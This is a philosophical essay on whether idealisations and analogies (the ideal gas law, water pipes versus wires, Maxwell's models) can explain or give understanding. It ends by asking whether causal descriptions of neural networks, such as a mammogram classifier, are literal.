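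Potochnik assumes that explanation and understanding are closely linked, and she drops the truth condition for both. This is a problem for Páez, who cites her and Elgin as allies. In a footnote to *Axe the X in XAI*, he says that a more pragmatic standard can replace the factivity condition on scientific explanation. If so, he can no longer reject causal descriptions of neural networks just because they fail that condition. His argument would then work only against people who accept the condition, such as Erasmus and his colleagues.

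In *Scientific Understanding: Truth or Dare?*, de Regt (2015) replaces truth with intelligibility as a condition on understanding. He argues that to understand a phenomenon is to be able to use a theory to generate predictions about it, and that the theory must therefore be intelligible, meaning that scientists value the features that make it easy to build models with. He also requires their inferences to be consistent and empirically adequate, or in line with what people observe. As Páez notes with approval, a theory can meet all these conditions and still be false.

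The problem of Ptolemy arises again here. Second-century astronomers found his theory intelligible, and it fitted what they could see reasonably well, so de Regt's standard seems to imply that they understood why Mars reverses. One could accept that they understood a good deal about when and where it reverses, but it is harder to accept that they understood why, because they would have explained it by an epicycle. A defender of de Regt's view could reply that standards of intelligibility change over time, but the motion of Mars does not depend on those standards.

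### How factivists account for idealisation

Michael Strevens thinks that idealisations serve to mark what makes no difference. On his view, a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero is using a false assumption to communicate a truth, namely that these forces do not affect how the pressure of a thin gas varies with its volume. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber that draws on Strevens, adds the necessary qualification that something may affect the exact value of a quantity and still be irrelevant to its rough value. For example, the forces between carbon dioxide molecules change the pressure in 25 litres by a fraction of one per cent, but they make no difference to its being about one bar. In one litre the forces do matter, and a physicist who still set them to zero would be wrongly marking them as irrelevant.

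Elgin agrees with much of this, but she disagrees with Strevens about the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey in a region rise and fall together. Strevens regards them as a mere schema, incomplete until someone adds how the particular animals live and breed. Elgin replies that the same pattern holds for cheetahs and gazelles and for starfish and molluscs, and that separate detailed accounts of each pair would conceal this. She is probably right that biologists learn something important from the equations as they stand. But they learn that many different populations follow the same pattern, which is true, so a factivist can accept it too.

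Another reply, which Páez calls moderate factivism, is that only the central claims behind someone's understanding have to be true, so peripheral falsehoods are harmless. The difficulty is saying which claims are peripheral. In the derivation of the gas law, Z is proportional to Vᴺ only because the molecules are assumed not to interact, and it is hard to call a premise peripheral when the conclusion depends on it.

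Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, avoids this difficulty by denying that the falsehoods are any part of the content of understanding, central or peripheral. They only enable people to understand, and the content consists of the truths that people extract from them. Lawler can therefore agree with Elgin that a falsehood may be valuable for being the very falsehood it is, and still hold that understanding is factive.

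Potochnik objects that an idealisation also represents the gas as being a way it is not. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* raises a related objection, that one cannot sort an idealised model into accurate and inaccurate parts. The false assumptions let scientists apply certain mathematical techniques, and they distort the model as a whole. This would be a serious problem for anyone who claimed that the true parts explain and the false parts contribute nothing, but Lawler's view does not seem to need such parts. A clock that is always five minutes fast never shows the right time, and no piece of it is the accurate piece, but anyone who knows this can tell the time by it. *Understanding Realism* likewise argues that people can gain factive understanding from inaccurate models.

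Sullivan and Khalifa are the least impressed by idealisations. They hold that the false part of an idealisation is never more than a convenience, which makes calculations easier or draws attention to something. To show this for gases, they turn to the virial equation, which physicists can derive from statistical mechanics without pretending that molecules do not interact:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

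The coefficient B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, C represents interactions among three, and so on. Adding terms can make the equation as precise as one likes. As the volume grows, all the terms after the 1 shrink towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law.

For one mole of the carbon dioxide, rewriting van der Waals's equation as a series of this form gives B = b − a/RT = 0.0427 − 0.1459, or about −0.103 litres. B/V is then −0.004 in 25 litres and −0.10 in one litre. That one term accounts for nearly all of the 0.4% and most of the 11%. Someone who works with the virial equation can therefore see that the interactions hardly matter in a thin gas and at what point they begin to matter, which the ideal gas law alone does not show. Sullivan and Khalifa add that the idealisation correctly marks the interactions as irrelevant only because these terms really do vanish. They conclude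 that whatever it contributes to understanding comes from the ways in which it is approximately true.

Sullivan and Khalifa deny that the false assumption is valuable for understanding as well as convenient, even if scientists would have been less likely to notice without it that the interactions are irrelevant. They give a deliberately silly example. Suppose some people could grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by imagining the particles as a community of sentient beings who had banished Einstein. The fantasy would lead them to a truth, but we would not therefore say that it had any value as knowledge.

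Elgin thinks that the virial equation often gives too much information. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that a speaker who says more than the occasion requires misleads her listeners, because they assume that whatever she mentions matters. Elgin believes that the same holds for understanding, since people shown the coefficients B, C and D will wonder what they are for. This is not very convincing for gases, because the series starts with the 1 that gives the ideal gas law, and a reader can be told to stop there. The dripping tap is a better example for her, because it is much less clear that a complete calculation would reveal the shape that all liquids share. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the existing examples can be read their way, and do not claim to have shown that no falsehood could contribute to understanding.

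The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Elgin defines understanding as non-factive but also requires it to be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that, on the best reading of her work, falsehoods are valuable only as a means of reaching the partial truths in a model. On the factive side, Jones points out in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the ideal gas law is exactly true of a gas made of non-interacting points, and argues that idealisations help fix what a hypothesis is about and so do not make it false. Potochnik's answer to this kind of argument is that the law may be strictly true of a pattern, but people wanted an explanation of a real gas, and no real gas consists of points.

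She also observes that hardly anyone on either side denies that idealisations are useful or that understanding needs some standard of accuracy. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to count the false assumption as part of the explanation or as a tool for finding it. Either way, Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that every sentence of the explanans be true is too strong for the explanations scientists give. Step 3 of Páez's argument is defensible only in a weaker form, which requires an explanation to be right about what the explanandum depends on.

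### A house fire and a fallen bridge

The weaker requirement makes sense of two examples that seem to conflict. Most epistemologists hold that understanding-why, at least, is factive. Duncan Pritchard, whom Páez quotes, imagines believing that vandals burned down his house when the real cause was faulty wiring. He plainly does not understand why it burned down. Páez responds with his engineer, who understands why the bridge fell even though she uses Newtonian physics. He concludes that the claim that understanding-why is factive holds only in simple cases, and becomes doubtful once people need idealisations and models.

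A more obvious difference between the two is that the owner of the house is wrong about the cause. Suppose the bridge fell because a rusted bolt gave way under a lorry. The engineer who says so is right, and the error in her physics is irrelevant. For a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second, the momentum given by Einstein's theory of relativity differs from Newton's by less than one part in a hundred trillion, so the bolt would have broken either way. Her case therefore does not count against moderate factivism, nor does it support the view that understanding-why is compatible with a mistake about the cause.

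Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have a test that distinguishes Pritchard's homeowner from the engineer. According to Páez, and to Siegel in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, they regard the ability to answer what-if questions correctly as understanding itself, not just a sign of it. A person understands better the more correct inferences she can draw about such questions and the more precise those inferences are. The homeowner would infer that a stronger lock would have saved the house and that new wiring would not, and both inferences would be wrong. The engineer would correctly infer that a sound bolt would have held.

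The test also shows what was wrong with Ptolemy's theory, even though the theory predicted well. If the earth went round the sun in half the time, it would overtake Mars about three times as often, and people would see Mars turn back that much more often. Ptolemy's theory attributes these reversals to Mars's own small circle, so it gives no reason to expect more of them if the year were shorter. The ideal gas law passes the test for volumes near 25 litres and does less well near one litre, which seems the right verdict on someone who understands gases only through that law.

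A person's inferences must be correct; it is not enough to have some. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, describes grasping as the ability to anticipate how a change in one thing would lead to a change in another. Astrologers and alchemists seem to have plenty of this ability. An astrologer can readily say, for example, how someone's week would have gone if they had been born in March. Grimm's explanation is that the ability is only conditionally reliable, because whether people grasp a real dependence or an imaginary one is largely a matter of how good their background beliefs are.

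Páez's objection that people cannot check many of these inferences is weaker than he supposes, because a statement can be true or false even if nobody can check it. People can also check many of these inferences. The engineer can put a sound bolt in a testing machine and load it. Inferences about a trained neural network are often even easier to check, since one can change the input and run the network again.

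Siegel objects instead that correct what-if inferences are not enough for understanding. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets a candidate a job. The candidate meets a future partner there, and they have children and later grandchildren. One account of how the letter led to the grandchildren recounts the job, the meeting, the marriage and the children. Another states that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, and adds that Lewis wrote it because the dissertation had impressed him, that it went by post, and that a member of the hiring committee admired his work. Siegel argues that both accounts are explanatory and answer equally many what-if questions, but that only the first gives understanding, because to understand, a person must see how each event bears on the outcome, as when following a story. Siegel's conclusion that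 people can have an explanation without understanding is the converse of Lipton's view that they can understand without an explanation.

Siegel is right that counting what-if questions is a poor way to measure understanding. But the two accounts answer different questions. A person who knows only about the post and the committee can say what would have happened if the letter had been lost, but not what would have happened if the candidate had taken the job and met nobody. The steps between the job and the grandchildren are exactly what puzzle her. If we consider which questions a person can answer, as well as how many, the test gives the result Siegel wants.

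### From idealisations to analogies

Nearly all of these arguments concern idealisations, and they do not automatically apply to analogies. An idealised model of carbon dioxide represents the gas itself, and a physicist can correct it term by term until it describes the real gas as closely as she likes. Water in a pipe, used as an analogy for current in a wire, remains a different system however many corrections she makes.

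Even so, one of Elgin's examples is very close to an analogy. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell modelled the electromagnetic field as a mass of spinning vortices with small idle wheels between them, like the wheels that engineers put between two gears so that both can turn the same way. Maxwell did not believe that the field contained wheels. The model showed that electric and magnetic forces are related in the same way as certain forces in a mechanical medium, and physicists could then apply to the field some of what they knew about machines. According to Elgin, the wheels reveal an abstract structure that is neither mechanical nor electromagnetic. On her view, an analogy can therefore be true enough, much as the ideal gas law is, and can give understanding. An analogy would also meet De Regt's standard if scientists could use it to make predictions that fit what they observe.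 If Potochnik is right that a false assumption can be part of an explanation because it reveals a pattern, it seems that a comparison could be too, for the same reason.

Factivists can accept the same analogies and describe them differently. One example is the student who learns from water pipes that two lamps in a single loop carry the same current. A moderate factivist would say that the claim she relies on is true and that the hollowness of the pipes is peripheral. Lawler's view implies that she understands the truth about the current and that the pipes only helped her reach it. Sullivan and Khalifa would regard the pipes as a convenience, since a physicist can get the same result from the fact that charge does not vanish or pile up in the wire.

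Strevens's account is harder to extend to analogies. Setting the forces between molecules to zero marks them as irrelevant, but only for people who know that they are not really zero. Nothing about a pipe similarly indicates that in a wire the width will matter and the bends will not, so the student has to learn from a teacher or an experiment which features to ignore. Analogies would have this disadvantage even if everyone agreed that explanations may contain falsehoods.

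None of these positions quite supports Páez's argument. On the factivist accounts, an analogy helps people understand by leading them to truths, and one could then state those truths in an explanation. On Potochnik's account, an explanation need not be wholly true. Many epistemologists treat understanding-why as factive but allow that objectual understanding may not be entirely factive. On that view, an analogy might give people an untrue but useful grasp of a whole network, even though it could not explain any particular output. Páez cannot take this view, because he agrees with Grimm that understanding-why is only objectual understanding on a small scale.

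Stuart and Wilkenfeld argue in *Understanding metaphorical understanding (literally)* (2022) that many famous scientific metaphors are good mainly for how they make people think, and much less for how they describe the world. A metaphor can improve people's existing ideas by making them simpler or more accurate. It can also change how people are inclined to picture a subject, so that they take in and work with information about it more easily. For instance, it hardly matters whether current literally "flows" if hearing the word helps a student stop thinking of a battery as sending electricity out to a lamp and start thinking of the circuit as one loop, in which a break anywhere stops the current.

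If they are right, whether an analogy is true of its target is often the wrong question to ask. But it still matters whether what people believe after hearing it is true. The same word "flows" could lead another student to expect electricity to run out of a cut wire. The metaphor would change his thinking just as much, but he would understand circuits less well than before.

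## Whether an analogy can state a truth about its target

Páez's premise is that analogies do not represent their targets truthfully. Whether he is right depends on what people assert when they draw an analogy. A teacher who compares a circuit to water pipes does not mean that wires are hollow. If she means that voltage is related to current as pressure is to flow, she is making a claim about circuits whose truth anyone can test with a battery and a meter.

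### Relations without resemblance

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) sets out an influential psychological theory of analogy. In this theory, people think of a situation in terms of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, being hollow is an attribute of a pipe, while having higher pressure at one end than at the other involves a relation. Some relations link other relations, as when the difference in pressure causes the water to flow. People interpret an analogy by carrying over relations, but not attributes, from the source to the target. When they carry over both, the comparison is an ordinary statement of likeness, such as that the Rhine is like the Danube.

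People who use an analogy do not carry over every relation from the source to the target. Gentner reports that they prefer relations that are connected to one another, especially by causes, to isolated ones. For example, they carry over the fact that pressure drives the flow in a pipe, but not the fact that the pipe is longer than the spanner next to it. They then infer what is missing in the target, and have to check that these inferences do not conflict with what they already know about it.

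On this account, the solidity of wires does not count against comparing them with pipes, because no one making the comparison claims that wires are hollow. But Gentner's theory concerns how people interpret analogies, and two systems can match well even when the conclusion is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that there may be simple life on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is very cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet life was more likely then than it is now, because cold is an obstacle to life.

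Hempel thought that explanations could do without analogies, but he stated exactly what would make one true. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he argues that the likeness that matters between two physical systems is a likeness between their laws. For example, replacing each term in the laws of water flow with its electrical counterpart gives a set of laws for current. He calls this a nomic isomorphism, meaning that the laws have the same form. "The pipe is a model of the wire" is therefore incomplete until one names the laws. The full sentence is true if one set of laws holds for the pipe, another holds for the wire, and the two sets have the same form.

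### Pipes and wires in numbers

In both systems, the flow equals the driving difference divided by the resistance:

water per second = difference in pressure / resistance of the pipe

current = voltage / resistance of the wire

The first is Poiseuille's law and the second is Ohm's. (The Stanford Encyclopedia says that Poiseuille's law is for ideal fluids, which must be a slip, since an ideal fluid has no viscosity and would meet no resistance.) The likeness goes further, because in both systems the resistance is proportional to the length *l*. It ends with the radius *r*:

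resistance of the pipe = 8η*l* / π*r*⁴

resistance of the wire = ρ*l* / π*r*²

η is the viscosity of the fluid, or how thick it is, and ρ is the resistivity of the metal, or how strongly it hinders current. Take a metre of pipe and a metre of copper wire, each with a radius of one millimetre. The viscosity of water is about 0.001 pascal-seconds, so the pipe's resistance is about 2,550 pascals for every millilitre per second. The resistivity of copper is about 1.68 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres, so the wire's resistance is about 0.00535 ohms. Suppose the pressure difference is 100 pascals, roughly the pressure under a centimetre of water, and the voltage is 0.01 volts.

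| | Water (millilitres per second) | Current (amperes) | Same factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.039 | 1.87 | |
| Twice the pressure or voltage | 0.079 | 3.74 | Yes: both double |
| Twice the length | 0.020 | 0.93 | Yes: both halve |
| Twice the radius | 0.63 | 7.48 | No: 16 times and 4 times |

A student who learns from an analogy with pipes that doubling the voltage doubles the current has learned something true about wires. She would also be right that a thicker wire carries more current, but if she inferred that a wire twice as thick carries sixteen times as much, she would overestimate the current by a factor of four.

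The difference arises because water touching the wall of a pipe stands still and slows the water next to it. Doubling the radius quadruples the cross-section, and it also quadruples the water's average speed because more of the water is far from the wall. In a wire, the metal hinders the charge throughout, so only the larger cross-section matters. Four pipes with a radius of one millimetre have the same total cross-section as one pipe with a radius of two, but together they carry only a quarter as much water. Four wires of the smaller radius carry the same current as one of the larger, which is why a stranded cable needs no more copper than a solid one.

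Hempel restricts the law for pipes to moderate speeds in fairly narrow pipes. Fast water in a wide pipe breaks up into eddies, and doubling the pressure then increases the flow by only about 40%. Someone who experimented with such a pipe and reasoned by analogy would falsely conclude that a wire doesn't obey the simple rule either.

Engineers have used the comparison in the other direction. Hempel mentions designers who test a large and costly system of water pipes on a small, cheap electric circuit. This works if the water flows smoothly and each part of the circuit has a resistance that matches that of the corresponding pipe. It would fail if the designers only matched the widths of the wires to the widths of the pipes.

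A person who says which relations she is carrying over, and stops before the radius, says nothing untrue about wires.

### Maxwell's imaginary fluid

The source of an analogy does not have to exist. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, presented in 1855 and 1856, Maxwell wanted a way to picture electric and magnetic forces. A line of force shows which way a small charged body would be pushed at each point along it, but not how strongly. Maxwell therefore imagined the lines as fine tubes carrying an incompressible fluid. The fluid speeds up where a tube narrows, and its speed can represent the strength of the force.

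For a single small charge, the tubes spread out from a point in all directions. The same volume of fluid crosses every sphere centred on that point each second. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the surface, so the fluid crosses it at a quarter of the speed. The charge's electric force weakens with distance in the same way. Maxwell did not believe the fluid existed and said that he was not proposing a physical theory. He claimed only that the fluid's motion could represent the forces in size and direction, which is true for charges at rest.

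Maxwell also recognised how little follows from a likeness between laws. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had noticed that the equations for steady heat flow through a uniform body are the same as those for inverse-square attraction. Replacing "source of heat" with "centre of attraction" and "temperature" with "potential" turns a solved problem about heat into a solved problem about attraction. Yet physicists at the time believed that heat passes between neighbouring parts of a body, whereas attraction acts across empty space. Maxwell remarked that someone who knew only the equations could not tell heat flow from attraction.

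Another of his examples is more worrying for explanation by analogy. When light enters water, it bends as a particle would if strong forces at the surface pulled it in. Many people long thought this was the true explanation. But such a particle would speed up in the water, and in 1850 Léon Foucault found that light slows down. The analogy is therefore true of the light's direction but not its speed. Those who relied on it were right about the angles but wrong about the cause, much like the astronomers who predicted the reversals of Mars with an epicycle.

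### Judging an analogy before the facts are in

When both laws are written out, anyone can see that the pipe analogy does not hold for the radius. But people usually need an analogy before they know the target's laws, and they would like to know in advance which inferences to trust.

In the 1960s Hesse proposed three conditions, which *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha 2015) illustrates with Hesse's comparison of the earth and the moon. Both are round, but only the earth has an atmosphere, and the question is whether the moon also has people. The first condition is that there be some observable likeness. Hesse called this a material analogy, in contrast to a formal analogy, in which two systems merely fit the same mathematical theory. Echoes and reflections are materially analogous, since people noticed the likeness long before they had theories of sound or light. The second condition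 is that the features within each system be causally connected. Roundness has little to do with whether people can live somewhere, so it hardly supports the conclusion. The third is that the known differences not include anything essential. People need air, so the inference to people on the moon fails.

These conditions rule out some good arguments. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the sparks he made in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Sparks are drawn to pointed metal, so he proposed an experiment to test whether lightning is too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal.

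Bartha replaces Hesse's conditions with two broader ones. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the source, to the feature one wants to infer, though the connection need not be causal. Second, there must be no known reason why the same connection could not hold in the target. To apply these conditions, one explains why the source has the feature, then checks whether the target lacks anything that explanation depends on.

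Suppose someone understands pipes but knows little about wires. A thicker pipe carries more water partly because it has more room, and a thicker wire has more room too, so she can reasonably expect it to carry more current. The factor of sixteen for a doubled diameter depends on the pipe's wall slowing the water. Unless she has reason to think a wire's surface slows the charge in the same way, she should leave the exact factor open. If she learns that the metal hinders the charge equally throughout, she should expect a factor of four instead. She can therefore tell in advance which of her inferences are risky, but not which are true. Bartha's conditions are likewise meant only to identify conclusions worth investigating.

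The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that no set of general conditions is enough to identify good analogical inferences. In a draft chapter called *Analogy*, Norton (2011) recalls that nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must travel through a medium, which they called the ether, because sound and water waves do. The inference involved a causal connection and looked strong at the time, but it lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. The physicists needed more facts to discover the mistake, because no rule of reasoning would have revealed it.

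Norton concludes that only some particular fact about the two systems can justify an inference by analogy. His main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew until the edge reached them, as the sunlit areas of peaks on earth do before sunlight reaches the plain. Some appeared as far from the edge as a twentieth of the moon's diameter, which is 100 miles if the moon's radius is 1,000 miles. A ray that grazes the surface at the edge and travels another 100 miles in a straight line is then √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005, miles from the moon's centre, so the peak it strikes must be nearly five miles high. Galileo gave the height as four miles.

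This calculation uses no facts about mountains on earth. According to Norton, it is justified because the dark patches on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The earth was just a convenient example of an uneven body under a light, and a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room would have worked as well.

Engineers seem to share this attitude. When hot gas flows through a cool tube, friction with the wall takes momentum from the gas, and the wall also takes heat from it. In the nineteenth century Osborne Reynolds suggested that the two processes work in the same way. Engineers still call this the Reynolds analogy, and they write it as an equation:

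*f* / 8 = *St*

The friction factor *f* measures the loss of momentum, and the Stanton number *St* measures the transfer of heat. If *f* is 0.02, for example, *St* should be 0.0025. Friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer, so the equation would save a lot of work if it were true. Engineers tested it by measuring both, and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for turbulent liquids and for any fluid that flows smoothly. This finding seems to count against the view that analogies are never true.

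Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, replies that the fact Norton has in mind is often what people are trying to find out. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that the compound, now called meperidine, might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. When he made the guess, he had no established fact to infer it from, and if he had waited for one, he would not have needed the analogy.

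Bartha is right about how researchers should decide what to test next. Norton's point matters more for deciding whether an analogy can explain, because an explanation has to be right about its target, and only facts about the target can make it right. But if those facts alone are enough, it is hard to see what the source contributes to the explanation.

### Hempel's case for dropping the source

Hempel argued that analogies are "inessential and can always be dispensed with" in scientific explanation. To explain the phenomena of a new field by analogy with an old one, scientists must show that the laws of the two fields have the same form, so they must first find the laws of the new field. Once they have found them, they can use those laws to explain the phenomena directly. For example, the current in a wire doubles because the voltage doubled and Ohm's law holds. Adding that water behaves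 similarly does not improve the explanation.

Hempel thought analogies had some use. Carl Friedrich Gauss saw that gravity, electricity and magnetism all weaken with the square of the distance, and worked out one mathematical theory for all three. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow compared deliberate human movement to a machine that corrects its own errors. Such machines can break down by swinging wildly from side to side, so Wiener and Bigelow wondered whether people ever do the same. Doctors already knew of patients who overshoot an object when they reach for it and then swing back and forth uncontrollably.

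An analogy can also show that something is possible. The French biologist Stéphane Leduc grew plant-like structures from chemicals, and they took in material from their surroundings and expelled waste. Some people had argued that nothing governed only by physics and chemistry could do such things, and Leduc's growths disproved this. But Leduc had no laws that explained the shapes of his growths, let alone the shapes of plants. Lipton would say that the growths gave people some understanding of how life could work. Hempel would agree that they removed an objection but deny that they explained anything.

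Sometimes one knows a rule and still needs the source. If a used car's price depends only on its make, age, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match on all of these have the same price. The rule does not give that price, so one has to look up what the first car sold for. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents such rules as an exception to the claim that a general law makes the source irrelevant. The exception concerns inference, however, since the first car's price is good evidence for the second's but does not explain it. Both cars cost what they do because of their age, condition and so on.

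The same goes for *In Defense of Analogical Reasoning*, by the philosopher Steven Gamboa. It responds to Joseph Agassi, who had argued that an analogy is either too vague to establish anything or replaceable by a generalisation. A coach might expect a good basketball player to be good at volleyball because the games are alike. If he can say how they are alike, he can reason instead that people who are tall, quick and good at jumping usually play volleyball well. Gamboa answers with studies that use rats to test whether a chemical harms men's fertility. Researchers have to weigh differences as well as similarities. For example, testosterone alone maintains sperm production in rats, but men appear to need a second hormone too. Gamboa argues that no generalisation captures this weighing. He may well be right, but he is defending the use of rats as evidence about men, and a chemical that lowers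 a man's fertility does so because of its effects in his body.

### Whether theories need analogies

The physicist Norman Campbell held in 1920 that analogies are an essential part of theories and not just an aid to finding them. To prove it, he invented a theory that had none. It has four quantities, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first two are constant and the last two are equal. A "dictionary" connects them with things that one can measure: (*c*² + *d*²)*a* is the electrical resistance of a piece of pure metal, and *cd*/*b* is its absolute temperature. Dividing one by the other gives

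resistance / temperature = (*c*² + *d*²)*a* / (*cd*/*b*) = 2*ab*

Since *a* and *b* are constant, resistance is proportional to temperature, which is roughly true of pure metals. The theory entails a known law, yet it is obviously worthless. Campbell thought this was because its equations did not resemble any known laws. If they didn't have to, he said, a schoolboy could explain any law in a day by trial and error.

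Hempel agreed that the theory was worthless, but for a different reason. He made up another in which *c* = *k*₁*a*/*b* and *d* = *k*₂*b*/*a*, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants, *c* is the resistance and *d* is one divided by the temperature. Multiplying the two equations shows that resistance divided by temperature equals *k*₁*k*₂, so this theory entails the same law. Each equation also resembles Ohm's law, since it makes one quantity proportional to another divided by a third. By Campbell's standard the theory should be respectable, but it is just as worthless as Campbell's. According to Hempel, neither theory has any further consequence that someone could test. He added that physics has often gained by departing from familiar laws. In Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, for example, electrons circle the nucleus without giving off energy, which the known laws of electricity did not allow.

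Hempel has the stronger argument here, but a weaker version of Campbell's claim is still plausible. Countless theories would entail any given law, and scientists cannot test them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a good analogy could be a reason to take one of these theories seriously, even if a theory doesn't need an analogy.

Hesse went further and argued that a purely formal analogy is useless for prediction, because the corresponding terms have nothing in common. The same wave equations may fit both sound and light, but they do not by themselves indicate which measurable property of light corresponds to pitch. People match pitch with colour and loudness with brightness because they already notice a likeness. She thought a theory stripped of its analogies might still entail the old results but would give no guidance on how to extend it to new ones.

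Maxwell's later work seems to support her view. His vortex model of the electromagnetic field led him to conclude that the material between the vortices must be elastic. He therefore added a term, the displacement current, to the law that relates magnetism to electric current. The new equations implied that electromagnetic waves exist, and experiments confirmed this in 1887. Many historians think that by then Maxwell was offering the vortices as a hypothesis about what the field is really like. Nappo (2021) disagrees in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, arguing that Maxwell used analogies throughout both to illustrate equations and to support new conclusions. He notes that Maxwell called part of the model awkward and denied that it existed in nature. On either reading, the vortices helped Maxwell reach the equations, and physicists still use the displacement current although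 they no longer accept the vortices.

That history supports Hesse's view of how theories develop and Hempel's view of what a developed theory needs. Some successful extensions, though, had no material analogy behind them. The philosopher Mark Steiner has argued that physicists in the early twentieth century, including Erwin Schrödinger, guessed new equations from purely mathematical similarities.

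Hesse had another argument, which would undermine Hempel's assumption that one can state the target's laws without mentioning the source. According to Bartha, she held that the terms of a theory get their meaning by metaphor, as scientists extend ordinary words to new things. If "current" and "resistance", for example, still depended on water and obstacles for their meaning, nobody could drop the source and keep the law. But a word's origin does not settle what people now use it to assert. The dependence is plausible for people who are just starting to use the words, but much less so for an electrician, who measures amperes with a meter and may never think of water.

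### Explanation or discovery

On Hempel's argument, analogy is important in discovery and teaching, but the comparison itself plays no part in explanation. This is a better reason than Páez's for denying that analogies explain, because it allows that an analogy may be entirely true. Anything true that the analogy conveys about its target could be stated without the comparison.

The conclusion does not depend on Hempel's view that explanations are deductions from laws. If explanations should cite causes instead, the voltage across a wire explains the current in it, and the pressure in a pipe somewhere else has no effect on that current. When people ask why two systems behave alike, the answer can be a general statement about both, with neither serving as the source for the other. For example, there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of even thickness and no electric force inside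 a hollow charged sphere, because both forces weaken with the square of the distance.

But Hempel's argument does not count against what people learn from analogies. A student might reason from water pipes that the second of two lamps is as bright as the first because the first uses up no current. Her evidence is weak, but her answer is true and gives the right reason. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to be true but did not require strong evidence for it, so her answer can be part of a correct explanation by their standard.

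The kinetic theory of gases is a larger example. Physicists took its laws of motion and collision from billiard balls, but they claimed that a gas does consist of molecules, not merely that it behaves as if it consisted of little balls. They estimated how many molecules there are, how fast they move and how far they travel between collisions. Hempel contrasts this with Kelvin's model of a molecule as a nest of metal spheres joined by springs. Asking Kelvin for evidence of the springs would have been beside the point, but people could ask for evidence of the molecules and get it. So a description that begins as a comparison need not remain an analogy. Even if people first described neural networks as causal mechanisms by comparing them with brains or machines, the truth of that description depends on whether one part of a network makes a difference to another.

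## Whether causal descriptions of neural networks are literal

In *What is Interpretability?*, the paper to which Páez is replying, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take causal talk about neural networks literally. They apply four existing theories of explanation to networks. The first is Hempel's deductive model, which explains something by deducing it from laws. The second is his statistical model, which explains an event by showing that it was probable, as when a doctor explains a patient's breast cancer by a gene that makes the disease likely. The third is Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical theory, which explains an event by describing the causal processes that led to it and how they interacted. The fourth comes from the new mechanists, whose examples are mostly from biology. They explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of a mechanism and what each part does, as textbooks do for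 how cells make proteins.

They also hold that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. Suppose someone explains why a steel ball rolled across a table by citing a nearby magnet and the law that magnets attract metals containing iron. Replacing that law with a dozen more detailed laws that together entail it, and adding the table's friction and the distance to the magnet, would make the explanation harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from true premises. On this view, people who call large networks unexplainable really mean that the explanations are too complicated to understand.

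### A mammogram classifier explained in four ways

Their example is a network that judges the density of breast tissue from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. Researchers trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with experts 77% of the time when choosing among four categories, and 87% when choosing only between dense and not dense. After a hospital began to use it, the figures were 90% and 94%.

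The network has 18 layers. Each of the first 17 layers slides small grids of weights across the image and calculates how strongly each patch matches each grid, an operation called convolution. The last layer turns the results into a score for each category. The four theories would explain how the network works as follows.

| Theory | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | Every weight and connection, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the highest score wins |
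| Statistical | The training procedure and the training images, which make accurate answers probable |
| Causal-mechanical | The convolutions, as causal processes, and the signals between units, as causal interactions |
| New mechanist | Units and layers, as parts, and signalling, as what they do |

(As Páez points out, the statistical explanation is about the network's accuracy and not about why it put a particular mammogram in a particular category.)

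Someone looking for a mechanism can also choose a level of detail. She could describe only the inputs and outputs, or the units and their connections, or the computer's electronic circuits. Erasmus and his colleagues stop at the units. They argue that every science treats some level as basic, and that nothing suggests the classifier's answers depend on peculiarities of the circuits.

### What passes between the units

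Páez's main objection relies on Salmon's own definition of a causal process as something that can carry a mark. A scratched car is a causal process because it keeps the scratch as it moves. If the car's shadow crosses a rough patch of wall, its outline becomes jagged but is smooth again once past the patch, so the shadow is not a causal process. A later version of the theory requires a causal process to carry a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. Páez argues that the "marks" passed between a network's units are only numbers, so calling them causal is "purely analogical". He rejects the new mechanists' theory for a similar reason. They identify the parts of a mechanism and their activities by physical properties such as location, and a mathematical function has no such properties.

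The comparison of units with nerve cells is an analogy, as Erasmus and his colleagues say. But whether units resemble nerve cells is a separate question from whether the value of one unit makes a difference to the network's answer.

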